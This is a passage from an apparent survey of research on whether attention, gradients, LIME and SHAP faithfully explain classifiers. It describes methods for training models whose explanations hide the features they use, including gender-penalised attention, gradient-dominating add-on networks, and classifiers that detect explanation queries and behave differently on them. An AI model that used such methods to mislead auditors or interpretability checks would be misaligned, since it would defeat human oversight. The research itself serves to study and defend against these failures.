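A mimic with different attention proves little if attention doesn't affect performance on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether it does by training networks that give every word the same fixed weight. F1 fell from 0.775 with learned attention to 0.706 with uniform weights on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It barely changed on the two news datasets, going from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball messages. Wiegreffe and Pinter left both news datasets out of the mimic experiment and kept SST, where F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.822, as a borderline case.

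This control shows whether a network could do the task without learned attention, not whether a given network uses the attention it has learned. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained similar networks with attention and then made the attention weights uniform without retraining. F1 fell by 10.0 points on IMDb and 9.8 on the hockey and baseball messages, compared with only 2.3 and 0.8 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks, which were retrained with uniform weights. A network trained with uniform weights can adapt its encoder to them, but one trained with learned attention may depend on that attention. The hockey and baseball dataset may therefore have been a better test case than its exclusion suggests.

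### How much attention varies between ordinary networks

The per-text search had lacked a baseline, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks in the usual way, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. On SST, the attention hardly depended on the seed, so a mimic with very different attention is unusual there. On the summaries of patients without diabetes, the ordinary networks already attended to quite different words from one another, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that large differences produced by an adversarial search are less impressive in such a case.

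Variation between seeds is a reasonable baseline for judging mimics, but it does not support the claim that attention is faithful. If two ordinary networks make the same predictions but attend to different words, they satisfy the third premise of the disproof without any adversarial training. Such a pair also shows that users would encounter the problem in practice.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten networks per dataset with identical settings but different random seeds. They used both LSTMs and convolutional networks, which combine each word with its near neighbours. On average, 40 to 60% of the units that an explanation ranked as most important differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers gave the same correct answer with high confidence but attended to completely different words.

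The explanations from gradients and LIME also changed with the seed. LIME's explanations may have differed partly because LIME samples at random, but the differences also suggest that the networks responded differently once words were removed. If so, the networks agreed on the test texts without computing the same function, and some of the differences in their explanations may be accurate. Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by averaging each network's parameters over the course of training, which cut the spread in accuracy by 72% on average.

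### Guiding a simpler network with the weights

The remaining control examines whether attention weights pick out informative words when no surrounding context is available. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a small network that processes each word separately and then averages the results using attention weights copied from another model. The copied weights stay fixed in training and testing, so the small network learns only what each word indicates. If a mimic's attention were as good an explanation as the base model's, they reasoned, it should be an equally good guide. The F1 scores were:

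| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Mimic (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the base model's attention weights than with weights it learned for itself. On IMDb, the base model's weights let it match the full BiLSTM even though it had no access to context. The network did badly with the mimic's weights on both sentiment datasets. A classifier that called every text positive would have an F1 of about 0.67 on either dataset, so the small network had learned almost nothing useful from the mimic's weights.

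On Anemia, the mimic's weights worked as well as the base model's (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive summaries and to a few telling words that a mimic can hardly avoid. They add that the mimic's attention was closer to the base model's on Anemia than on the other datasets, with a JSD of about 0.58 against more than 0.61. That difference looks too small to explain much by itself. The mimic may have moved its attention from some telling words to others, which would raise the JSD without making the weights less useful.

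The guides came from mimics trained with λ at 0.001, whose attention differs more from the base model's than that of the mimics chosen for the main results. On Diabetes, the mimic behind the 0.503 result also imitated its base model poorly, with an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775. On IMDb, the mimic that supplied the guide classified as well as its base model, so the IMDb comparison is more informative.

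### Whether a useful guide is a faithful explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the base model's attention weights contain a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. Faithfulness, however, concerns how one particular network reached its decision. Suppose someone put all the weight on the words in a review that appear in a list of sentiment words. Those weights would probably guide the small network well too, although they carry no information about any BiLSTM. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar warning about explanations that help human users, and it applies equally when the user is another network.

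The base model computes its attention after processing the whole text. In a review with both praise and criticism, it could put its weight on the words that fit its verdict, and the small network could then predict the verdict from the weights. The small network's good performance would show that the weights are connected with the base model's decision, but not that the base model used those words to reach it.

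Work on larger models also shows that the usefulness of attention weights for training another model is different from their faithfulness to the model they came from. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) used attention weights from one version of an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model to train another. Both versions improved more with the stronger version's attention weights than with the weaker version's, so the benefit seems to have depended on the ability of the version that supplied them. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 20 pretrained image models and found that some are poor sources of attention for a new model. Those models still used their own attention weights in every computation, so a failed transfer does not show that the weights misdescribe the model they came from.

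The poor results with the mimics' weights have a similar explanation. Suppose a mimic's BiLSTM carries the information from "great" into the hidden state at "film", and the attention layer gives "film" the highest weight. The small network receives only the word "film", from which it can learn nothing about the review, even though the mimic did base its prediction on the hidden state at "film".

### Where a mimic keeps the information

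Two later studies support this account. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) built mimics with the same loss in two ways. They either reused all the base model's parameters and optimised the attention directly for divergence, or trained an entirely new network. Both methods gave a JSD of 0.67 on IMDb, but accuracy fell from 90% to 76% with the first and stayed at 90% with the second. They argue that if a network needs the same information to be equally accurate, the new network must have moved that information into different hidden states.

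They also measured how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread over the words of the text, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The average was 0.71 for an ordinary BiLSTM on IMDb. Attention in that network correlated much better with the gradient-based importance of the hidden states (Kendall's τ = 0.77) than with the importance of the words (τ = 0.36).

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) sorted the mimics' hidden states for each text by attention weight and used mutual information to estimate how much the states at each rank revealed about the network's output. In ordinary BiLSTMs of the same design, the rankings by attention and by mutual information agreed closely, with an average τ of 0.92. In the mimics, τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. The mimics therefore still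 gave more attention to the hidden states that revealed more about the output, even though these were at different words.

A mimic's attention can therefore be a poor guide to the words it relied on but a fair guide to its own hidden states. The estimates of Wen and colleagues are averages by rank over a whole dataset, and they note that their analysis does not extend from the hidden states back to the input. Together with the guided networks, though, these estimates suggest that the mimics refute the claim that attention shows which words a network relied on, since the words a mimic highlights are weak predictors of the label on their own. Attention could still show which hidden states contributed most in both networks, provided that they arrange the information differently and so reach similar decisions through different computations.

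### Repeating the experiment on other tasks

Wen and colleagues rebuilt the mimics on seven classification datasets, with mixed success:

| Dataset | Accuracy | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.664 |
| IMDb | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.482 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.021 | 0.464 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| Anemia | 0.91 | 0.020 | 0.384 |
| SST | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.316 |
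| Tweets on drug reactions | 0.87 | 0.001 | 0.194 |

The AG News pair is the most striking in the table because the mimic has nearly opposite attention but makes almost the same predictions. However, uniform attention does just as well on that dataset, so someone who claims faithfulness only for tasks that need attention can reject this pair as a counter-example. Results also varied between the two studies. With the same λ, the SST mimic of Wiegreffe and Pinter had a JSD of 0.514, compared with 0.316 here.

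Wen and colleagues could not extend the method to question answering or natural language inference, where training did not produce attention that differed from the base model's. The question-answering texts were short artificial stories in which one to three sentences determine the answer, so the network may have had few other words to attend to. Wen and colleagues report the failure in a single sentence and do not list the values of λ they tried, so it is weak evidence that such mimics don't exist. The failure is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that, in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the attention changed the outputs most on question answering over news stories.

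### Making mimics harder to build

Tutek and Šnajder traced the ease of moving attention to the encoder. Training a classifier doesn't require the hidden state at each position to preserve the identity of its word, so the hidden states can all come to encode the final prediction. They tested this by computing the prediction from one hidden state at a time, giving it all the attention. In an ordinary network, the average probability from a single position was 0.71 for correctly classified SST sentences, although most words in a sentence are neutral.

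They then tried four ways of tying each hidden state to its own word:

- They appended the word's embedding to the hidden state.
- They added the embedding to the hidden state.
- They penalised the distance between the hidden state and the embedding.
- They trained the network to guess hidden words from context alongside its main task, which is known as masked language modelling.

The penalty lowered the single-position average on SST from 0.71 to 0.59, because neutral words gave probabilities closer to one half. It also made predictions depend much more on attention. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones cut F1 on IMDb by 56 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary network. With the learned weights in place, the penalty lowered performance on IMDb only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1.

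Mimics of these networks were harder to train. Tutek and Šnajder used JSD instead of KL divergence in the loss and plotted the same kind of curve. They showed the results for masked language modelling and reported that the other variants behaved comparably. For the same difference in attention, these mimics' predictions differed more from their base model's than was the case for mimics of the ordinary network, except at one point on Diabetes. This links the original mimics' success to a property of the encoder that training can change. It fits the result of Mohankumar and colleagues, who made predictions sensitive to shuffled attention by making the hidden states less alike.

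Tutek and Šnajder were reluctant to draw conclusions from mimics. One of their objections is that copying the base model's predictions, mistakes included, pushes the mimic towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. This makes it harder to find a mimic that attends differently, but a mimic must make the same mistakes to show that equal decisions can come with different attention. A network that is merely as accurate may decide differently on many texts. This limits what the experiment by Meister and colleagues shows, because they report accuracy and JSD for their mimics but not TVD.

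Their other, more damaging objection is that a high JSD does not distinguish a mimic that attends to irrelevant words from one that attends to different but equally relevant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "moving", two networks could each highlight one of them, and neither heatmap would be absurd. To tell the cases apart, Tutek and Šnajder would compare the attention with words that people judge relevant, but that comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

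*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses unstable attention differently, by training a replacement for a network's attention weights. The replacement is trained to keep the predictions close to the original ones, to keep the highest-weighted words largely the same, and to ensure that small changes to the weights barely affect the prediction. In one example, an ordinary network classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. When the wording changed to "This movie is just plain terrible", its prediction leaned towards positive. With the replacement weights, the network still classified the reworded sentence as negative, with 98.9% confidence.

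The last condition conflicts with the remedy of Tutek and Šnajder, who want predictions to change when the attention does. Hu and colleagues describe an ideal network as one whose output would stay the same however much the attention changed. Attention would then have no influence on the prediction, which was Jain and Wallace's objection to it. In practice, the method protects only against small changes. But because it preserves the words that the original attention ranked highest, it also preserves any error in that ranking. It makes the explanation more repeatable, but not necessarily more faithful.

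### Mimics of transformers

Meister and colleagues ran the closest replication on a transformer, using a network with two layers and one attention head per layer. On IMDb, newly trained mimics reached a JSD of 0.64 with 87% accuracy, compared with 89% for the base model. On SST, the JSD was 0.57 and accuracy fell by one point. On the hockey and baseball messages, the mimic was slightly more accurate than the original. When they kept the base model's parameters, accuracy on IMDb dropped to 71%. The pattern matches the BiLSTM's, so the result does not depend on recurrence.

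That network is tiny compared with current language models, which have dozens of layers and many heads in each. Such a model has no single set of attention weights to show as the explanation, and an experimenter would have to decide which heads the mimic should change. Dangal and Shakya's experiment on models that generate text does not address this, because they changed the attention inside trained models instead of training mimics.

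*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes the faithfulness of attention weights as still debated and avoids the dispute. It approximates attention patterns with short programs, substitutes the programs into the model and measures how the model's behaviour changes. This tests whether a program describes the attention accurately enough to replace it. Neither experiment addresses whether a large language model could be trained to give the same answers with very different attention.

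## Models built so that explanations miss the words they use

When a mimic and its base model attend to different words, the difference alone doesn't show which heatmap is wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the explanation should miss. They choose words that a classifier needs for its accuracy, or build a network from parts whose roles they know, and then check whether the explanation leaves out what the network uses. An explanation that contradicts this separate evidence of what the model relies on is unfaithful, so the argument doesn't have to assume that models making the same decisions reason in the same way.

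### Penalising attention to words that a task needs

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, listed certain words for each task, such as "she", "he", "Ms." and "Mr.", and trained classifiers to do the task while giving those words little attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which measures errors against the true labels:

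penalty = −λ ln(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 4.6 if the listed words get 99% of the attention, 0.69 if they get half, and 0.01 if they get 1%. A network can lower the penalty by ignoring the words or by using them while putting little attention on them. If the words improve accuracy, the rest of the loss favours using them.

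Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss trains a model's attention to differ from a base model's, but doesn't control which words receive it. The word-list penalty affects only the listed words, so the network can still attend to other informative ones.

The main task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies. Over 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the association between gender and occupation by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. To find out whether gender words helped, they trained networks on biographies with those words removed. BERT reached 97.2% accuracy with the gender words and 95.0% without.

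BERT has many attention heads, so they tried penalising the average head and, more strictly, the head that gave the listed words the most attention. With the stricter version and λ at 0.1, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without the listed words | Accuracy with them, no penalty | Highest head's attention to them, no penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Highest head's attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
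| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | below 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Sentiment with an added sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | below 0.01% |
| Admission from reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 76.7% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the penalty removes practically all attention to gender words and lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. The network is still 2.1 points more accurate than the one trained without those words, so it almost certainly uses them for some biographies. But 2.1 points is only about 106 of the 5,037 test biographies, and the network trained without gender words classified most biographies correctly. A heatmap that leaves out "Ms." could therefore be accurate for any given biography.

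Two of the other tasks give stronger evidence. In the gender task, the pronouns in each biography determined its label. In the sentiment task, each text combined a sentence from a film review with a random opening sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty applied to the whole review sentence. A network that has only the Wikipedia sentence can only guess. BERT classified 90.7% of the texts correctly, though even the head that attended most to the review gave it less than 0.01% of its attention, so the heatmap must be wrong for a large share of the texts.

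The method sometimes failed on smaller networks. On the sentiment task, the penalty reduced a BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. On the reference letters, where the listed items were the applicant's rank and percentile, the stronger penalty (λ = 1) cut a BiLSTM's attention to them from 4.9% to below 0.01%. But its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.2%, slightly below the 74.7% of a BiLSTM trained without the rank and percentile. The penalized network had apparently stopped benefiting from them, so its low attention to them may have been accurate.

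Jain and Wallace had excluded from their conclusions tasks that output text. Pruthi and colleagues included four such tasks, and in three of them the task defines which input word the network needs. To reverse a sequence, for instance, a network must take its first output word from the last input word. An ordinary network gave the right input words 94.1% of its attention. Under the stronger penalty, that share fell to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

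English-to-German translation was harder to manipulate. Attention to the matching English words fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. A network with uniform attention scored only 18.5, so attention still helped translation even when it no longer showed which words corresponded.

### Where the information went

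To find out how the networks still used words that got almost no attention, Pruthi and colleagues took trained gender classifiers and set the attention on pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly because its recurrent connections had carried the information about gender into the hidden states of neighbouring words, much as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's mimics. The attention weights misrepresented which words this network used, but they correctly reflected how little the hidden states at the pronouns contributed.

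The simplest network applied attention directly to word embeddings, so no information could move between words beforehand. The stronger penalty cut its attention to pronouns from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its accuracy was still 99.2%. Setting the attention on pronouns to zero in this kind of network lowered accuracy to about 50%. The network had still been using the pronouns, because training had made their embeddings much larger to offset the very small attention weights.

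This works because a word's contribution to the weighted average is its weight multiplied by its vector. A word with a score of 2 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 1.6. If its weight is 0.01, it contributes the same amount with a score of 160.

The mimics did not rule out the claim that attention shows which vectors contribute most, even if it doesn't show which words. This network is a counter-example, because the vectors that decided the answer got hardly any attention. However, the failure concerns the raw weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would probably have revealed the pronouns.

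BERT normally lets every word exchange information with every other, so Pruthi and colleagues blocked exchange between the listed words and the rest. Only a special marker, whose final hidden state BERT uses for classification, could collect information from both groups. They tested where the information went only in the smaller networks, so its route through BERT is less certain.

The solution also varied with the random seed. In the sequence tasks, some networks attended one or two positions away from the correct word. Others put all their attention on the first hidden state, which could contain information about the whole sequence.

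### Whether people notice

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each of three BiLSTMs that distinguished physicians from surgeons, with words highlighted according to attention. One model was trained normally, one with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss, and one with the penalty. All three relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy. The students judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, and after each set they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

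| Network | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

Training with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word, which the students did not find credible. The penalised network's heatmaps still highlighted words like "medicine".

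The ratings are weak evidence because they come from only three participants. The gap between averages of 2.67 and 3.00 is a difference of one point in total. The students agreed almost perfectly on the yes-or-no question, probably because they could answer it by looking for a highlighted gender word. In an experiment with 200 participants, described in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) also found that misleading explanations of text classifiers can fool people, but they altered the explanations directly instead of building a model that would produce them. Both experiments measure plausibility. The evidence that the penalised networks' heatmaps are unfaithful comes from the accuracy comparisons.

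### Adding a second network with steep gradients

Many researchers trusted gradients more than attention weights because the input gradient depends on all of a network's parameters, whereas attention weights come from one part of the network. Jain and Wallace had judged attention by its agreement with gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) that a developer can manipulate gradients too.

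"Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable" adds the outputs of a second, smaller network to those of a trained BERT classifier, which is left unchanged. The second network is trained to give nearly the same score to every label and to have a large gradient at chosen words. Adding the same amount to every label's score doesn't change the probabilities, so the original classifier still determines the prediction. But the gradient of the combined output is the sum of the two networks' gradients, so the second network can dominate the attribution.

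In one version the chosen word was the first word of the text, whatever it was. In another, the chosen words were stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". The attribution multiplied each word's gradient by its embedding, took the absolute value and divided by the total over all words. This table gives the percentage of texts in which the first word got the highest attribution:

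| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, combined | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Physician or surgeon | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The combined network gave the same label as the original for 99% of sentences in SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and for 98% of inference examples. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, still ranked the first word highest for 98.3% of SST-2 sentences. The construction also raised the share of sentences in which the first word ranked highest from 2% to 81% on an LSTM.

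Wang and colleagues kept the original classifier inside the combined network, where it supplies almost all of the decision. This construction is the evidence for what the network relies on, and a test with HotFlip supports it. HotFlip replaces words one at a time, starting where the gradient is largest, until the label changes. With the original sentiment classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of sentences. With the combined network, HotFlip typically replaced the first word first, and 31.4% of sentences needed two replacements. The large gradient at the first word did not mean that replacing it would change the decision.

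Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a physician-or-surgeon classifier, reusing a second network they had trained for sentiment. Combining the two networks moved the gradient attribution of gender pronouns from 15% above that of the average word to 56% below it. With integrated gradients, the pronouns still scored well above average. This case is weaker than the SST-2 result because the original gradients showed only a faint sign of gender bias and the validation set had only 313 biographies.

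### How a small change in output can come with a large change in slope

A function of one variable shows why this is possible. Take any smooth function f(x) and add a small, fast wave:

f(x) + 0.001 sin(10,000x)

Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to a function f changes its output by at most 0.001, because a sine is always between −1 and 1. The slope of the added term is 0.001 × 10,000 × cos(10,000x) = 10 cos(10,000x), which ranges from −10 to 10. If f has a slope of 2 at x = 0, the new function has a slope of 12 there. Gradients satisfy implementation invariance, but that requirement doesn't apply here because it covers only networks with exactly equal outputs, and these outputs differ slightly.

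The gradient of the new function is correct, since the function really is that steep at x = 0, but it does not measure how much x matters to the output. The slope describes only extremely small changes in x, and a larger change crosses many waves that cancel out. The slope is an even worse measure for text, because each word's embedding is a fixed point and no real text contains a word that differs from "great" by a millionth. A network can therefore give the right output for every real text and still have almost any slope at those points.

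Integrated gradients handle the one-variable example well. They add up the slope along the whole path from the baseline, so the steep rises and falls cancel. From a baseline of 0, the wave changes the score of x by 0.001 sin(10,000x), which is at most 0.001. This follows from completeness, which requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline.

With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Suppose we add 0.001 sin(10,000(x − y)) to a function of two variables and explain its output at x = y = 1. Since x and y are equal along the whole path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), the added term has a slope of 10 in x and −10 in y throughout. The score of x therefore rises by 10 and that of y falls by 10, although the added term never changes the output by more than 0.001. This works only where x and y are nearly equal, but it shows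 that two functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different integrated gradients.

Wang and colleagues succeeded in manipulating integrated gradients when they also regularised the original classifier by training it further with a penalty on its own gradients. The first word then ranked highest in 47.8% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 2.8% without this step. The step probably helps because the second network's integrated gradients also favour the first word but are usually too small to matter next to the original classifier's. Accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.7% for the original. For natural language inference, the same step raised the share of first words ranked highest only from 2.5% to 5.6%.

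Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example in which the outputs are exactly equal on all real data. A bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with both features scaled to similar sizes, so gender dominates. Suppose that everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The bank adds tax as a feature and changes the score to

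0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes the decision appear to depend on money.

The example works because real applicants never differ in income without also differing in tax, while the gradient measures the effect of changing each one alone. Anders and colleagues proved a general version. If real data vary in far fewer directions than the input has dimensions, any classifier with bounded gradients can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on all real data and has almost any chosen pattern of gradients. They confirmed this on image classifiers and left language to future work. As a remedy, they proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which real data vary.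 In the bank example, this gives both versions of the score the same explanation.

### Classifiers that treat LIME's and SHAP's queries differently

Misleading gradients do not affect LIME and SHAP, which use only a model's outputs. But these methods run the model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to build classifiers that both methods explain wrongly.

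The experiments used tables of data, mostly about people. LIME can add random noise to every feature in such data, so a feature that is always 0 or 1 may become 0.6. SHAP replaces some of a person's values with typical values from the data, which can produce unlikely combinations. The constructed classifier has two rules and a detector that chooses between them. It applies a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look like the explanation method's queries. The explanation therefore mostly describes the harmless rule, even though the biased rule decides real cases.

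Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), crime statistics for 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third, and the harmless rule used one other feature. The table shows how often the construction kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation, and how often its decisions matched those of the biased rule.

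| Dataset | LIME misled | Agreement (LIME version) | SHAP misled | Agreement (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME results are hard to dispute. On real cases, the classifier's decisions match a rule that uses only race or gender, yet LIME nearly always ranks another feature as most important. In one COMPAS example, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the other feature's from 0 to 0.42.

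The SHAP results are less clear. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the constructed classifier's decisions differed from the biased rule's, so the detector must have sent many real cases to the harmless rule. For those cases, SHAP may have been right not to rank race first. SHAP also did better when the harmless rule combined two features, with race displaced from the top position in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities.

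The effect depends on the detector. When Slack and colleagues used detectors that could not tell real records from queries, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first. A classifier built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, because the two methods make different queries. This supports the advice of Wang and colleagues to use several explanation methods, as different from one another as possible. Wang and colleagues do not settle whether a single model could mislead all of the methods.

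None of the three datasets contains text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) outlines a similar design aimed at leave-one-out scores, in which the model applies one rule to original inputs and another to inputs that lack a feature. For text, how easily the detector could identify altered inputs would probably depend on the explanation method. LIME deletes words at random, and a result like "movie great. I it." is easy to recognise as damaged, but leave-one-out deletes only one word, which in a long review often leaves a normal sentence.

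The closest test on text altered the input instead of the model. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes a program that rewords texts to shift LIME's explanations of BERT and two related classifiers. On two of three measures, the rewording changed the explanations at least twice as much as LIME's own instability does. In one tweet, the word "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. This result relies on the prediction assumption, but the classifier may have processed the reworded tweet differently. The result therefore doesn't show LIME missing a word the classifier is known to use.

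Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, rebuilt the classifiers of Slack and colleagues on the same datasets and looked for a way to recognise the false explanations using only real data. If an explanation ranks race as the most important feature, their check finds the real cases closest in race and measures how well the classifier's decisions on them predict the decision being explained. In all ten comparisons, the true explanation scored higher than the false ones. Two older measures, which alter the inputs, failed in three and seven of the ten, respectively.

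This check measures whether a feature predicts the classifier's decisions, not whether the classifier uses it. If postcode closely tracked race in the data, an explanation that ranked postcode first would also score well, even if the classifier never used postcodes.

### Whether the user knows how the model is built

Ju and colleagues object that the constructions of Wang and Slack work only on a user who treats the model as a black box, examining its inputs, outputs and attributions but not its structure. They see no good reason to use attribution methods that way. People call a deep network a black box because its calculations are too complicated to follow, not because they are hidden. Someone who knew that a classifier contained a second network with uniform output, or a detector that switches between two rules, would not take its attributions at face value.

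The objection limits what these two constructions prove. They refute the claim that gradients or LIME are faithful for every model, but they don't test the narrower claim that the methods are faithful for models without such additions. But people use attribution methods because they can't follow a network's calculations. If they have to examine those calculations first to know whether an attribution is reliable, it is less useful to them.

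The objection is much weaker against the networks of Pruthi and colleagues. Their BiLSTM has the same layers and connections as an ordinary one and differs only in its learned parameters. A user who knew its structure perfectly would still not know that its attention was misleading, but knowing its training loss would help. Pruthi and colleagues likewise conclude that any insight from attention weights depends on knowing the training objective.

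### Auditors who cannot look inside

In some uses, the reader of the explanation cannot find out how the model is built. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A developer looking for errors in her own model wants a true explanation and has full access to the model, so the reply of Ju and colleagues fits her situation. A bank that must explain to an applicant why it refused a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

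Slack and colleagues designed their experiment for this second setting. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and has to let customers and regulators query it. The regulators can run LIME or SHAP on the classifier but can't look inside it, so even with better practice they couldn't avoid using an attribution method on a black box.

The reply is weaker for gradients and attention. An auditor needs the network's parameters to compute gradients, and can then examine its structure as well. A company that computes the gradients itself and hands over only the heatmap doesn't need a specially built network, because it could alter the heatmap. The construction of Wang and colleagues matters most for auditors who have a model's parameters but run standard software on them without studying the model, a practice that Ju and colleagues criticise.

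Requiring companies to publish their models would remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, expect strong resistance to this where models are valuable intellectual property, so they examined what auditors can do when the model stays private. Their auditor sees only a sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. Each explanation amounts to a simple rule that should match the model in a small region around one case. To check the rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region.

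Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink, and with many features the regions can be extremely small. If a region contains one in a million of the cases that occur, the auditor must collect about a million cases to expect one inside it. Their result covers LIME and gradient explanations but not SHAP, which doesn't define such a region. They conclude that auditors of complex models need more access to the model itself.

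*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that query access is not enough.

An auditor who can only query a model doesn't have to depend on explanations, and Bordt and colleagues argue that testing the model's decisions directly is usually better. In the COMPAS experiment, the biased rule gave every African-American defendant one label and everyone else the other, and the classifier built to mislead LIME agreed with that rule on every real case in the test set. LIME did not rank race as the most important feature for any of those defendants, but a table of decisions by race would have exposed the bias.

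## Identical explanations where the decisions differ

Researchers usually look for two models that decide differently but get the same explanation by randomising a trained model's weights and explaining both versions on the same input. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

### Randomised image classifiers

The test comes from work on images, where an attribution scores each pixel and people view the scores as a heatmap. The largest classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* was Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. The experimenters randomised its layers in 17 stages, working from the output to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. They compared the heatmaps by eye and with several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if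 the rankings are unrelated.

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same heatmap of a bird for a trained network and a fully random one. This method is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network. Plain gradients changed substantially between the two networks.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of the bird remained visible after many stages, and the rank correlation stayed high when the experimenters ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early drop for integrated gradients on an Inception network.

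A linear model with four pixels reproduces this split. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight. Suppose the pixels are (0, 0, 0.9, 1) and the learned weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.3). The scores are (0, 0, 0.45, −0.3). With random weights of (−1, 3, −0.6, 0.4), they are (0, 0, −0.54, 0.4). The black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so both heatmaps show the shape of the image. The bright pixels' scores also keep their order in absolute size, but the third pixel now counts against the class instead of for it.

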